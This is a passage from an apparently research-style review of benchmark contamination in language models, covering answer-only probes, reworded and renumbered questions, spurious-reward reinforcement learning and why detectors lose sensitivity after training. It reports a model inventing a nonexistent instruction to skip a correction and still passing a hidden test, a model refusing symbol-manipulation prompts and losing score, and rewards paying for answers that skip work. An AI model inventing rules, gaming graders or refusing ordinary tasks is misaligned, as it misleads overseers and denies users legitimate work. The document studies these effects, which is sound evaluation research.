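| GPT-4o | GSM8K test set | 55.7% | 53.0% | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 38.0% | 32.9% | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K test set | 54.9% | 53.7% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | MATH-500 | 39.6% | 37.6% | 0.549 |

Lan and colleagues call GPT-4o's contamination definitive on both tests. This is reasonable for MATH-500, where the gap is about 5 points. On GSM8K the gap is only 2.7 points, not much more than the 1.5-point gap on questions that were not in Qwen2.5-Math's training data.

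Lan and colleagues found no clear sign of contamination in GPT-5.1, and suggest that OpenAI filtered its training data more aggressively. The results for Qwen2.5-Math make this hard to accept. Judged by accuracy alone, Qwen looks even cleaner than GPT-5.1 on MATH-500, with a gap of 1.6 points. Yet its base version could restore more than half of the MATH-500 questions from 60% of their text. The probe detected Qwen's contamination only through token probabilities. The first token of the correct answer averaged a probability of 0.356 on the originals and 0.269 on the renumbered versions. Lan and colleagues couldn't get these probabilities for GPT-5.1, so they would have missed a similar trace.

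The two results for Qwen also show that a model can have largely memorized a test's questions without being able to state the answers directly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that Qwen's training data contained problems together with detailed solutions. If so, the model may have to write out a memorized solution to reach its answer, and a probe that forbids working would mostly miss this. The comparison isn't perfect, because Lan and colleagues probably used the version of Qwen2.5-Math trained to follow instructions.

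### How much can models compute without writing?

A correct forced answer is weaker evidence of memorization the more a model can compute silently. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 28% on GSM8K, 26.9% on MATH and 3.3% on AIME problems without a chain of thought, compared with 97%, 98.3% and 76.8% with one. Lan and colleagues got almost the same GSM8K result for their Qwen3 model, which scored 27.8% on the original problems and 27.1% on the renumbered versions. Silent computation therefore probably explains nearly all of that model's correct GSM8K answers.

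Some newer models solve more problems without written working if they are given filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 upwards, before they answer. The filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of fairly easy competition problems correctly with no working and 51% with filler. The extra positions may have helped it recall some answers, but additional computation is the more natural explanation.

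Models' ability to do tasks without written reasoning is growing more slowly than their ability with it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures each model by how long people need for the tasks it can do half the time. Without written reasoning, this length has doubled roughly once a year, about half as fast as Kwa and colleagues found for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research acknowledges that some of its benchmark questions test factual recall, so part of the trend may reflect memory.

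The Zero-CoT Probe will become less sensitive as models get better at computing answers silently. Suppose a model has memorized 20% of a benchmark's answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. If it can compute 30% of the answers silently, memory adds 14 points to its score on the originals. If it can compute 80%, memory adds only 4 points, because it would have got most of the memorized answers right anyway. Testers can avoid this by choosing questions that are too hard to answer silently. For most models, AIME problems are still much better for this than GSM8K.

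Closed models are also difficult to test because they may reason where the tester can't see it. Lan and colleagues' instruction seems to have worked on GPT-5.1. The model scored 54.9% on GSM8K, about the same as GPT-4o, and it should have scored well above 90% with lengthy hidden reasoning. But Lan and colleagues warn that such instructions may stop working as developers train models more heavily to reason step by step. Hidden reasoning would raise the scores on both sets and close the gap, so a contaminated model would look uncontaminated.

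A tester could also run the probe on the AIME problem that Opus 4.5 answered with 237, but the number replacing 2025 would need different exponents in its prime factorization, because the probability depends only on those exponents. Replacing 2025 (3⁴ × 5²) with 144 (2⁴ × 3²) would leave the answer at 237. Replacing it with 675 (3³ × 5²) would change the probability to (64 − 8 − 4 + 1)/64 = 53/64 and the answer to 117.

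## Reworded and renumbered questions

Testers can also reword a question or change its numbers, while keeping it complete and letting the model write out as much working as it needs. Rewording leaves the correct answer the same, while renumbering changes it. If a model scores lower on the changed questions, some of its original score may have come from memory.

What the model has memorized determines which change lowers its score. The table shows what to expect from a model that has only one way to get the answer. The last column covers a more drastic change, in which a small edit to the question makes the usual method fail.

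| How the model gets the answer | Reworded item | Renumbered item | Edited so the usual method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls it from the question's wording | Wrong | Wrong, often with the old answer | Wrong, often with the old answer |
| Recalls it from the question's meaning | Right | Wrong, often with the old answer | Wrong, often with the old answer |
| Applies a remembered method | Right | Right | Wrong, because it misapplies the method |
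| Solves the problem afresh | Right | Right | Right, unless the new problem is too hard |

Real results are less tidy than the table because most models can get an answer in more than one way. Still, the table shows that a rewording test can detect memorization only if the model's memory depends on the exact wording. Qwen2.5-Math kept most of its advantage on GSM8K questions after testers reworded them.

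### Renumbering the divisor problem

The 2025 AIME problem is easy to reword. Someone writes each divisor of 2025 on its own card and tosses a coin for each card to decide whether to keep it. What is the probability that the least common multiple of the kept numbers is 2025? The coin tosses make every subset equally likely, so m + n is still 237.

Changing the numbers takes more care, because replacing 2025 with a number that has the same exponents, such as 784 = 2⁴ × 7², leaves the answer at 237, so a memorized answer would still be correct. Changing the question can fail in the same way. Asking for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a greatest common divisor of 1 also gives 237, because 12 of the divisors are multiples of 3, 10 are multiples of 5 and 8 are multiples of both, the same numbers as in the original count.

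Replacing 2025 with 675 does change the answer, to 117. Of the 4,096 subsets, the number that work is

2¹² − 2⁹ − 2⁸ + 2⁶ = 4,096 − 512 − 256 + 64 = 3,392.

Wrong answers to this version are useful too. A model that repeated Claude Opus 4.5's mistake of subtracting 1 for the empty set would get 3,391/4,096, which is in lowest terms, and answer 7,487.

| Number in the question | Correct answer | Answer after the same slip | Answer recalled from the original |
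|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 237 | 60,671 | 237 |
| 784 | 237 | 60,671 | 237 |
| 675 | 117 | 7,487 | 237 |

Answering 7,487 is an ordinary mistake, as uninformative about memory as most other wrong answers. Answering 237 is much stronger evidence of recall, because if a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the thousand possible AIME answers, only about one in a thousand would be 237. The model might also have taken 675 for a misprint of 2025, but then it must have remembered the original question.

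### New problems of the same kind

Testers can avoid leaked questions by writing new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, when GSM8K was still a leading test of mathematical ability. Their set, GSM1K, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

The researchers put much of their work into making the new problems as hard as those in GSM8K. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, and they discarded a problem if a second person got a different answer. They showed people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one new, and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People picked it 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two old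 models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Other models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, but the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of GSM1K.

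If memorization caused these drops, they should be larger for models more familiar with GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity as the average log-probability each model assigned to the characters of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned the text higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but if the main text is right, the square is about 0.13, and familiarity accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranking.

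The exceptions show why the link is loose. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest familiarity score and its instruction-trained version had the highest, yet the two had similar drops. The Llemma models had high scores but hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. One Mistral-based model with a low score had one of the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model used in its training conveyed correct reasoning for GSM8K problems. They also suggest that some developers collected practice problems similar to the benchmark, or picked the version of their model that scored best on GSM8K. Any of these could make a model do better on GSM8K than on new problems, even if it hadn't memorized any answers.

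### Old answers to new questions

If testers lightly edit a benchmark problem instead of writing a new one, they can count how often a model repeats the original answer. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and had 12 mathematically trained PhD students edit each one in two ways. The original method still works after the simple edit but fails after the hard one. Both edits change the answer but leave as much of the text as possible. The table shows accuracy for six of the 18 models, and how many of their wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem.

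| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Old answers, simple edit | Old answers, hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 0 of 14 errors | 9 of 60 errors |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 2 of 25 | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 4 of 106 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 6 of 116 | 13 of 171 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | 6 of 135 | 10 of 203 |
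| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 13 of 258 | 14 of 263 |

MetaMath-13B's drop after the simple edits is the best evidence here that exposure raised a score. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers may use, and 115 come from its test set. MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training-set problems but rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%, on the test-set problems. If the new numbers had simply made the problems harder, accuracy should have fallen on both sets. Huang and colleagues found that the other models' drops after simple edits also came mainly from the training-set problems, though most of those drops were much smaller.

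Few of the errors repeated the old answer. Across all 18 models, the old answer made up 110 of 2,438 errors after simple edits (4.5%) and 215 of 3,309 after hard edits (6.5%). Some of these must be coincidences, since small whole numbers are common answers. If the models had relied mainly on memorized answers, old answers should have appeared far more often. MetaMath lost most of its advantage on the training problems, yet only 13 of its 258 errors after simple edits were old answers. It may have memorized whole solutions that it couldn't adapt to new numbers.

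A model can also give the original problem's answer without having memorized it. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the question asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter has to sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices satisfy this, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for the three sitting together but not for the second presenter being in the middle, and answered 1/12. It could have calculated that answer by solving the easier problem.

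In another case, a model did the new calculation but seemed to remember what the original problem asked for. The original problem was to find all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation. The edited version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest n. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer. It was right in the other 15. Neither number is in the original solution, so if memory caused the mistake, it was memory of the question. However, requests for every solution are common in mathematics, and the model may have misread the edited question.

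*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a science task in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro considered making an extra correction to its calculation but decided against it, writing that its instructions forbade this. The task contained no such rule, and a review found no earlier source for it in the tools the model had used. The resulting value, 5.703, passed the hidden test. The model may have been remembering another version of the task, although models also invent instructions.

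Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization. They count any remembered method that a model applies where it no longer works, so these figures are not rates of memorized answers. The overall drop in accuracy after hard edits doesn't measure memorization either, because those edits make the problems harder by design.

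The study also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the hard edits, o1-mini then solved 24 problems it had previously got wrong and failed 24 it had got right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 and lost 27. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since a model's answers vary between attempts. But if a solution that the model can read and compare with the new question sometimes misleads it, a remembered one probably can too.

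### Removing the right option

Many subjects have no numbers to change, so Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, changed the options of multiple-choice questions instead. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which made that the correct choice. They tested 16 models on 13,346 MMLU questions and on 950 university-entrance questions that had never been public. All the models did worse. Their accuracy on the English MMLU changed as follows for five of them:

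| Model | Original options | Right option replaced | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The drops are relative, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53% is a loss of 46 points from a score of 86. The journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), describes the change as a way to break any link between question and answer that a model may have memorized.

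Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" probably doesn't stop a memorized answer from helping. For example, a model that has memorized "gecko" as the answer to a question about a hawk's prey can choose "None of the other answers" when gecko is missing from the options. A model that has memorized only the letter of the correct option may not even need to read the options, since the replacement presumably keeps the same letter.

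A loss of memory also can't explain a score as low as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9%. Blind guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers point out that "none of the others" is seldom correct in ordinary tests, and a model could learn this without having seen any MMLU questions. The new version also requires more knowledge, because a student has to know that every other option is wrong instead of just recognizing the correct one.

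The comparison with private questions gives a better idea of what memory contributes. The average relative drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private English questions. Models can't have memorized the answers to questions that were never public, so something else must have caused the 50% drop. Prior exposure might account for the 7-point difference, but so might differences in subject and difficulty.

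Translation gives no clear sign of memorization either. The 2025 version treats larger drops in a test's original language as a sign of contamination, but MMLU was written in English, and the average drop was slightly larger in Spanish (58%). The 2026 version calls the differences between languages minimal.

### From a lower score to memory

The inference from a drop to memorized answers depends on four premises:

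1. The changed questions are as hard as the originals.
2. Each changed question is still intact, meaning that it is clear and has the answer the grader expects.
3. The drop is larger than sampling noise.
4. The model isn't sensitive to the change for some other reason.
5. So the model got some of the original answers from memory.

New numbers can accidentally make a question harder. The best safeguard is a comparison that rules out difficulty as the cause of the result. Zhang and colleagues timed people on both sets, and Huang and colleagues could compare problems from the training and test sets. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made no comparison with people, who might also do worse when the correct option is missing. A tester can also make the changed question easier. The 675 version of the divisor problem has fewer subsets to count than the original, so if a model solves only the original,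 the arithmetic probably didn't cause its failure on the new version.

Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 11 well-known puzzles and planning problems into code for a program that solves them. They then disguised each problem, turning Sudoku, for example, into a game of placing queens in different garments on a chessboard. GPT-4 recognized this game as a variation of Sudoku, and all three models wrote much the same code as before, recalling the problem by its meaning despite the new wording.

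All three models failed on another disguised problem, originally about scheduling car production. The new version was about knapsacks, with a required quantity for each type, but the models treated these quantities as a single total. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that the models had learned the car problem in training. However, the new text says only that the company "must make a certain number of different knapsacks", which could easily mean one total.

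The researchers also added misleading sentences, which make it even less clear that the questions still posed the same problems. They told the models to "maximise" the number of garments on the board, then counted any attempt to maximize something as an error. No model got more than five of the 11 problems right with these additions, but the models may have been following the instructions they were given.

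A model may also treat an edit as a misprint and answer the original question instead. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of elementary-school problems, and scores fell by more than 50% on average. To rule out misprints as the cause, the experimenters tried a prompt stating that the question was correct. Scores on the changed problems improved somewhat but stayed far below those on the originals. The prompt also generally lowered scores on the original problems, so it may have made the models look for tricks.

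*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* also reworded 100 MMLU questions. The six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. These drops are small for such a short test. If rewording changed whether a model was right on 15 questions, ten for the worse and five for the better, its score would fall by 5 points. Even if each change were equally likely to go either way, a drop at least that large would occur about 15% of the time.

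Averaging over six models helps less than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions and one badly worded paraphrase could cause all of them to answer incorrectly. The study emphasizes drops of 19.8 points in law and ethics, but each subject had only about 17 questions. It also gives two averages for the original questions, 61.5% and 66.0%, so the drop on the indirect versions could be 7.0 points or 11.5. GPT-4o wrote all the new versions and scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals. Its own phrasing may be easier for it, in which case a different writer could have changed the results.

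Models can do worse on altered questions for reasons unrelated to memorization. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways, some of which scrambled the text's layout. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 exam when the text snaked across the page horizontally, but 65% when the same text ran vertically. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mostly because it refused to process prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A tester who saw only its score might have mistaken those refusals for severe memorization.

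Ordinary paraphrases can also raise or lower a score. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail a benchmark question in its original wording and then answer a paraphrase correctly. Memory of the original wording can't explain this. If a model is inconsistent about wording in general, that inconsistency probably also explains some of the questions it answers only in their original form. Testers should therefore subtract the number of questions a model gets right only when reworded from the number it gets right only in the original wording. Ideally, they should also measure the same inconsistency on questions the model can't have seen.

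*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) checks its paraphrase test on models whose fine-tuning data is known. The researchers fine-tuned 74 copies of Llama 2 7B, each on a single benchmark. Some copies trained on the original test questions, others on paraphrases of them, and a control group only on the legitimate training set. This shows how much leaked material is needed for the test to detect contamination, and whether ordinary practice on similar questions produces false positives. The researchers then applied the test to 47 public models and found that contamination raised their scores but rarely changed their order.

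### When the score doesn't fall

A model can memorize every answer in a test and still do equally well on the changed questions, if it can also solve them. Suppose it solves a share s of the changed questions, has memorized a share m of the original answers, and is equally likely to have memorized easy and hard ones. It gets the original questions right if it can solve them or remembers the answer, so

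original score = s + m(1 − s)

drop = m(1 − s).

Qwen2.5-Math solved 96.2% of the renumbered GSM8K problems when it could write out its working. Even if it had memorized all of the original answers, its score could have dropped by at most 3.8 points.

This probably explains why the strongest models did so well on GSM1K. Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations, that these models could solve the new problems anyway or that their developers had been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data. They favor the first because Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the training data only for its largest model.

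Newer models are even harder to test this way. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average, and all the models coped relatively well with what the study calls semantic substitutions, presumably its closest changes to ordinary rewording. GPT-5.4 could be solving AIME problems afresh, or it could be recognizing them by their meaning once it has deciphered the text, so the small drop isn't evidence of clean training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that contamination has recently become much worse, even in models that have had only pretraining, and warns that there may be leaked questions even when its probe finds none.

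A new set of questions may also leak. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1K private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025. If a model trained after that date does equally well on GSM8K and GSM1K, it may have seen both.

A correct answer to a changed question doesn't show where the original answer came from. *ReverseMath* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues which suggests that the same model can both memorize and genuinely reason, so accuracy alone can't separate the two. If Opus 4.5 answered 117 to the 675 version of the divisor problem, that would show it can count the subsets, but not that it got its original answer of 237 by counting them.

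## What reinforcement learning does to memorized answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same weakness as final-answer grading, because a model can earn the reward whether it derives the answer or recalls it. Unlike a benchmark grade, the reward also changes the model.

### One reward for the whole response

A popular training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and each response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

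advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of a response more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Chen, Li and colleagues point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that every token in a response has the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces or discourages sound steps, false steps and the final answer alike.

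Suppose a model that has memorized 160 writes four responses to the question about Jack's books:

| Response | Written steps | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 80 = 960, 960 / 6 = 160 | 160 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 12 × 80 = 960, 960 / 6 = 150 | 160 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 12 × 80 = 960, 960 / 6 = 150 | 150 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 × 80 = 960 | 960 | 0 | −1 |

Response 2 gets the division wrong but still gives the memorized answer, and it receives the same reward as response 1. Responses 2 and 3 have the same steps and differ only in their final answers, so the training updates to their faulty division cancel out. After the line "960 / 6 = 150", training makes 160 more probable and 150 less probable, so the model becomes slightly more likely to give an answer that contradicts its own working.

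The reward also favors sound steps here, because nothing cancels the push toward response 1's correct division. Without the memorized answer, a faulty division would almost always earn no reward, so memorization weakens the pressure to get the steps right. If the model recalled 160 every time, all four responses would earn 1, equal to the group mean, and the rewards would provide no signal for changing the steps, good or bad.

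This applies only to training problems whose answers the model has already memorized or learns during training. One example is the triangle problem where Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 for the area, an answer that training had rewarded because the problem was mislabeled.

### Rationales written from the answer

Some earlier training methods gave the model the answer on purpose. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes its own training examples. The model tries each problem with written steps, and STaR keeps the responses that end in the correct answer. When the model fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes steps that lead to it, a process the researchers call rationalization. STaR then removes the hint and fine-tunes the model on the question, steps and answer, as if the model had never seen the hint.

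Without rationalization, the model would learn nothing from the problems it couldn't solve. Knowing that Jack's books have 160 pages each might help it notice that it forgot to divide by 6, and training on the corrected steps would teach it something useful. But the model might instead invent three piles of books to get from 480 to 160. Both derivations end in 160, so a filter that checks only the answer keeps both.

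With the hint removed, the invented version is very close to a reconstructed derivation, except that the answer came from the prompt instead of memory. Training on many such examples could teach a model to write steps toward an answer it already has without saying so. This habit would be useless on a new problem, where the model has no answer to work back from, but memory could supply the answer to a leaked one. Fine-tuning on the question together with its answer could also create that memory.

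### Random rewards that raised scores

If reinforcement learning can bring out memorized answers, it might raise a benchmark score even when the rewards carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found gains of this kind and started a dispute over their cause. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 at the start, with five different rewards:

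| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the random and wrong rewards, or got worse. The training problems came from a separate collection, so the random rewards can't have taught Qwen the answers to MATH-500, and whatever raised its score must already have been in the model.

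*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the model's gains from training to memorized answers, because the model could complete many MATH-500 questions from their opening words. Shao and colleagues argue instead that training brought out useful habits, especially writing solutions as Python code. Both papers start from clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability.

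With a limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and a negative one stops lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so between these limits the pushes cancel out on average. Above the upper limit only downward pushes still count, and below the lower limit only upward ones do. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit and drift back. A token at 0.85 can't cross the upper limit, because that would require a probability above 1.02, so any net push it gets is upward.

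Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably raised the score, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. They initially left the exact mechanism open, but in a revised version from February 2026 they name the clipping bias as the explanation.

### Freshly generated arithmetic

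To test the memory explanation, the researchers behind *Reasoning or Memorization?* needed problems that Qwen couldn't have seen. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One of the five-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592.

Models almost never get every decimal right, so an all-or-nothing reward would hardly ever pay out. The researchers used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, it is

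reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 8,586.5 would earn about 0.75. The squares alone add up to 8,586, so a model that skipped the whole fraction in the middle would earn more than 0.999. Even here, the reward can pay for an answer whose steps leave out most of the work.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length, five steps and ten, and kept 300 for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the original model's best result in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding bad answers and penalizing good ones made performance collapse. Llama also improved only with correct rewards, but it never passed the original Llama's best result in 16 attempts.

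The paper concludes that this rules out strong mathematical ability as the cause of the MATH-500 gains. That conclusion is too strong, because the two experiments differ in more than leakage. MATH-500 has varied problems stated in words, where choosing a good approach matters a lot. In RandomCalculation, the approach is obvious and the difficulty is exact arithmetic, so writing code that never runs may not help much. Such a habit could therefore raise the MATH-500 score without helping on RandomCalculation.

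The researchers also compared Qwen's responses before and after training. They used the same 0-to-1 measure of word overlap that Lan and colleagues applied to unfinished questions:

| Reward | MATH-500 | Five-step arithmetic | Ten-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Wrong answers | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The higher overlap on MATH-500 has been taken as a sign that the model was retrieving memorized text. But overlap may be lower on arithmetic because those responses are full of long decimals, which may differ between any two attempts, even from the same model. Comparing pairs of responses from the untrained model would show how much overlap to expect on each test. Random rewards may also leave responses more similar than correct rewards do simply because random rewards teach the model less.

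### Code that never runs

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, which the model could not run. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of the responses with code were correct, compared with 28% of those without. (One of their tables gives 35% for the responses without code, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it.

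To test whether the code caused the improvement or was only correlated with it, Shao and colleagues also changed the model's use of code directly. They made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", and in other runs they rewarded only responses that contained no Python. The table compares their results with what each explanation predicts.

| Test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | If training brings out memorized answers | If training brings out the coding habit | Result |
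|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious rewards, tested on the 2025 AIME | No gain | A gain, if code suits the problems | −0.4 to +4.5 points |
| Starting in Python, with no training | No clear prediction | A gain | +15.0 points on MATH-500 |
| Rewarding a boxed answer only without Python | The gain remains | The gain shrinks | No gain |
| Rewarding a wrong answer only without Python | The gain remains | The gain shrinks | Same gain on MATH-500, smaller gains on harder tests |

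The 2025 AIME results support memory as an explanation, since the same kinds of reward raised 2024 scores by about 10 points. But 4.5 points is little more than one question on the AIME. The best evidence for the code habit is the 15-point gain from a single opening sentence, which involved no training. Code can't be the whole explanation, though, because rewards for wrong answers still raised scores without it. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may also reduce repetition.

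The two explanations also overlap. Qwen2.5-Math invented the program output that gave 601 for a 2024 AIME problem, but the number itself probably came from memory. If leaked questions appeared in its training data with Python solutions, starting an answer in Python could help the model recall them. This would fit Shao and colleagues' report that the model stops using code when a familiar question gets a new story. But they also report that it stays accurate when the numbers change, which a memorized answer can't explain. A useful test would be to change the numbers in the MATH-500 problems and measure how much of the gain from random rewards remains.

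### Later evidence on random rewards

Yan and colleagues found further signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized answers. As the model trained on wrong rewards, they tracked its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. On MATH-500, the official answers became more predictable while the full text became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. On LiveMathBench, Qwen made small gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think the model had probably learned to lay out its answers better.

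The researchers also estimated how many of the gains depended on recall. During training, 128 of the MATH-500 questions went from wrong to right. A detector trained on the model's activations flagged 79 of these as likely recall. When the researchers dampened the neurons they associate with recall on the flagged questions, 19 answers became wrong again. The detector didn't flag any of the 30 questions from the 2025 AIME or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

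Those 19 answers are about 15% of the 128. The true share that depends on memory may be higher, because dampening a few neurons may not block every memory. It may be lower, because dampening could easily disrupt answers the model had only recently started getting right.

Other studies found gains that neither explanation fits well. Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful training signal, and report that random rewards also helped Llama and QwQ models. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen and may have been trained on the same tests, but Llama had shown little sign of having memorized MATH-500. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of task. Llama almost never used code on those tasks before or after training, so any habit that training brought out must have been something other than using code.

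*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 on random strings of tokens instead of math problems and assigned the rewards at random. The strings appeared either alone or with an instruction to solve the math problem and show its reasoning, and the two versions had sharply different results. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behavior the model already has, and that random updates sometimes reinforce it. A model can't rehearse the answers to particular questions by training on random strings, so this supports the habit explanation, at least for OLMo-2.

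The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* calls the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Both explanations are probably partly right for Qwen on MATH-500. The model had clearly memorized much of the test, but it also gained from starting in Python. The review warns that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

### How training hides contamination

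Reinforcement learning can also make leaked questions harder to detect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models at two stages, while turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model and after a model had learned to reason at length.

The first stage used six benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME, each split in half. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on ordinary training problems plus the questions in one half of each benchmark, with full solutions from a stronger model, and then trained further with GRPO.

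Each of the ten detectors tested scores questions by how likely they are to have leaked. The detection rate is the chance that a leaked question scores higher than one that didn't leak, so guessing gives 50%. The Loss detector uses the probability the model assigns to its own responses. LiRA compares this probability with that of a reference model, and assumes the tester has access to similar training data.

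| Fine-tuning data | GRPO data | Average benchmark score | LiRA detection | Loss detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.41% | | |
| Clean | Clean | 40.53% | | |
| Clean | With leaked questions | 39.72% | | |
| With leaked questions | None | 47.23% | 89.13% | 75.48% |
| With leaked questions | Clean | 45.55% | 80.14% | 61.26% |
| With leaked questions | With leaked questions | 44.96% | 74.89% | 58.80% |

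GRPO on clean problems removed much of the evidence of contamination but only some of the score advantage. The contaminated model still scored 5.02 points higher than a clean model with the same training. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at 7.14 points, but their baseline is a clean model without GRPO. More GRPO lowered detection further, and after 156 steps, Loss and two similar detectors performed close to chance.

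Training the Qwen model on leaked questions only during GRPO didn't raise its score compared with clean GRPO. The training was short, and a reward can only reinforce an answer that the model already produces. Memorizing new answers this way is probably much slower than learning them from written solutions.

Wang and colleagues trace the loss of evidence to clipping. After the leak, the model assigned fairly high probability to its correct responses to leaked questions. Its correct responses to unseen questions varied more, and some were very improbable. Clipping limits the influence of these improbable responses, so training mainly reinforces the typical ones. Responses to unseen questions have more room to rise in probability, and they catch up with responses to leaked ones. This shrinks the difference in probability that some detectors rely on.

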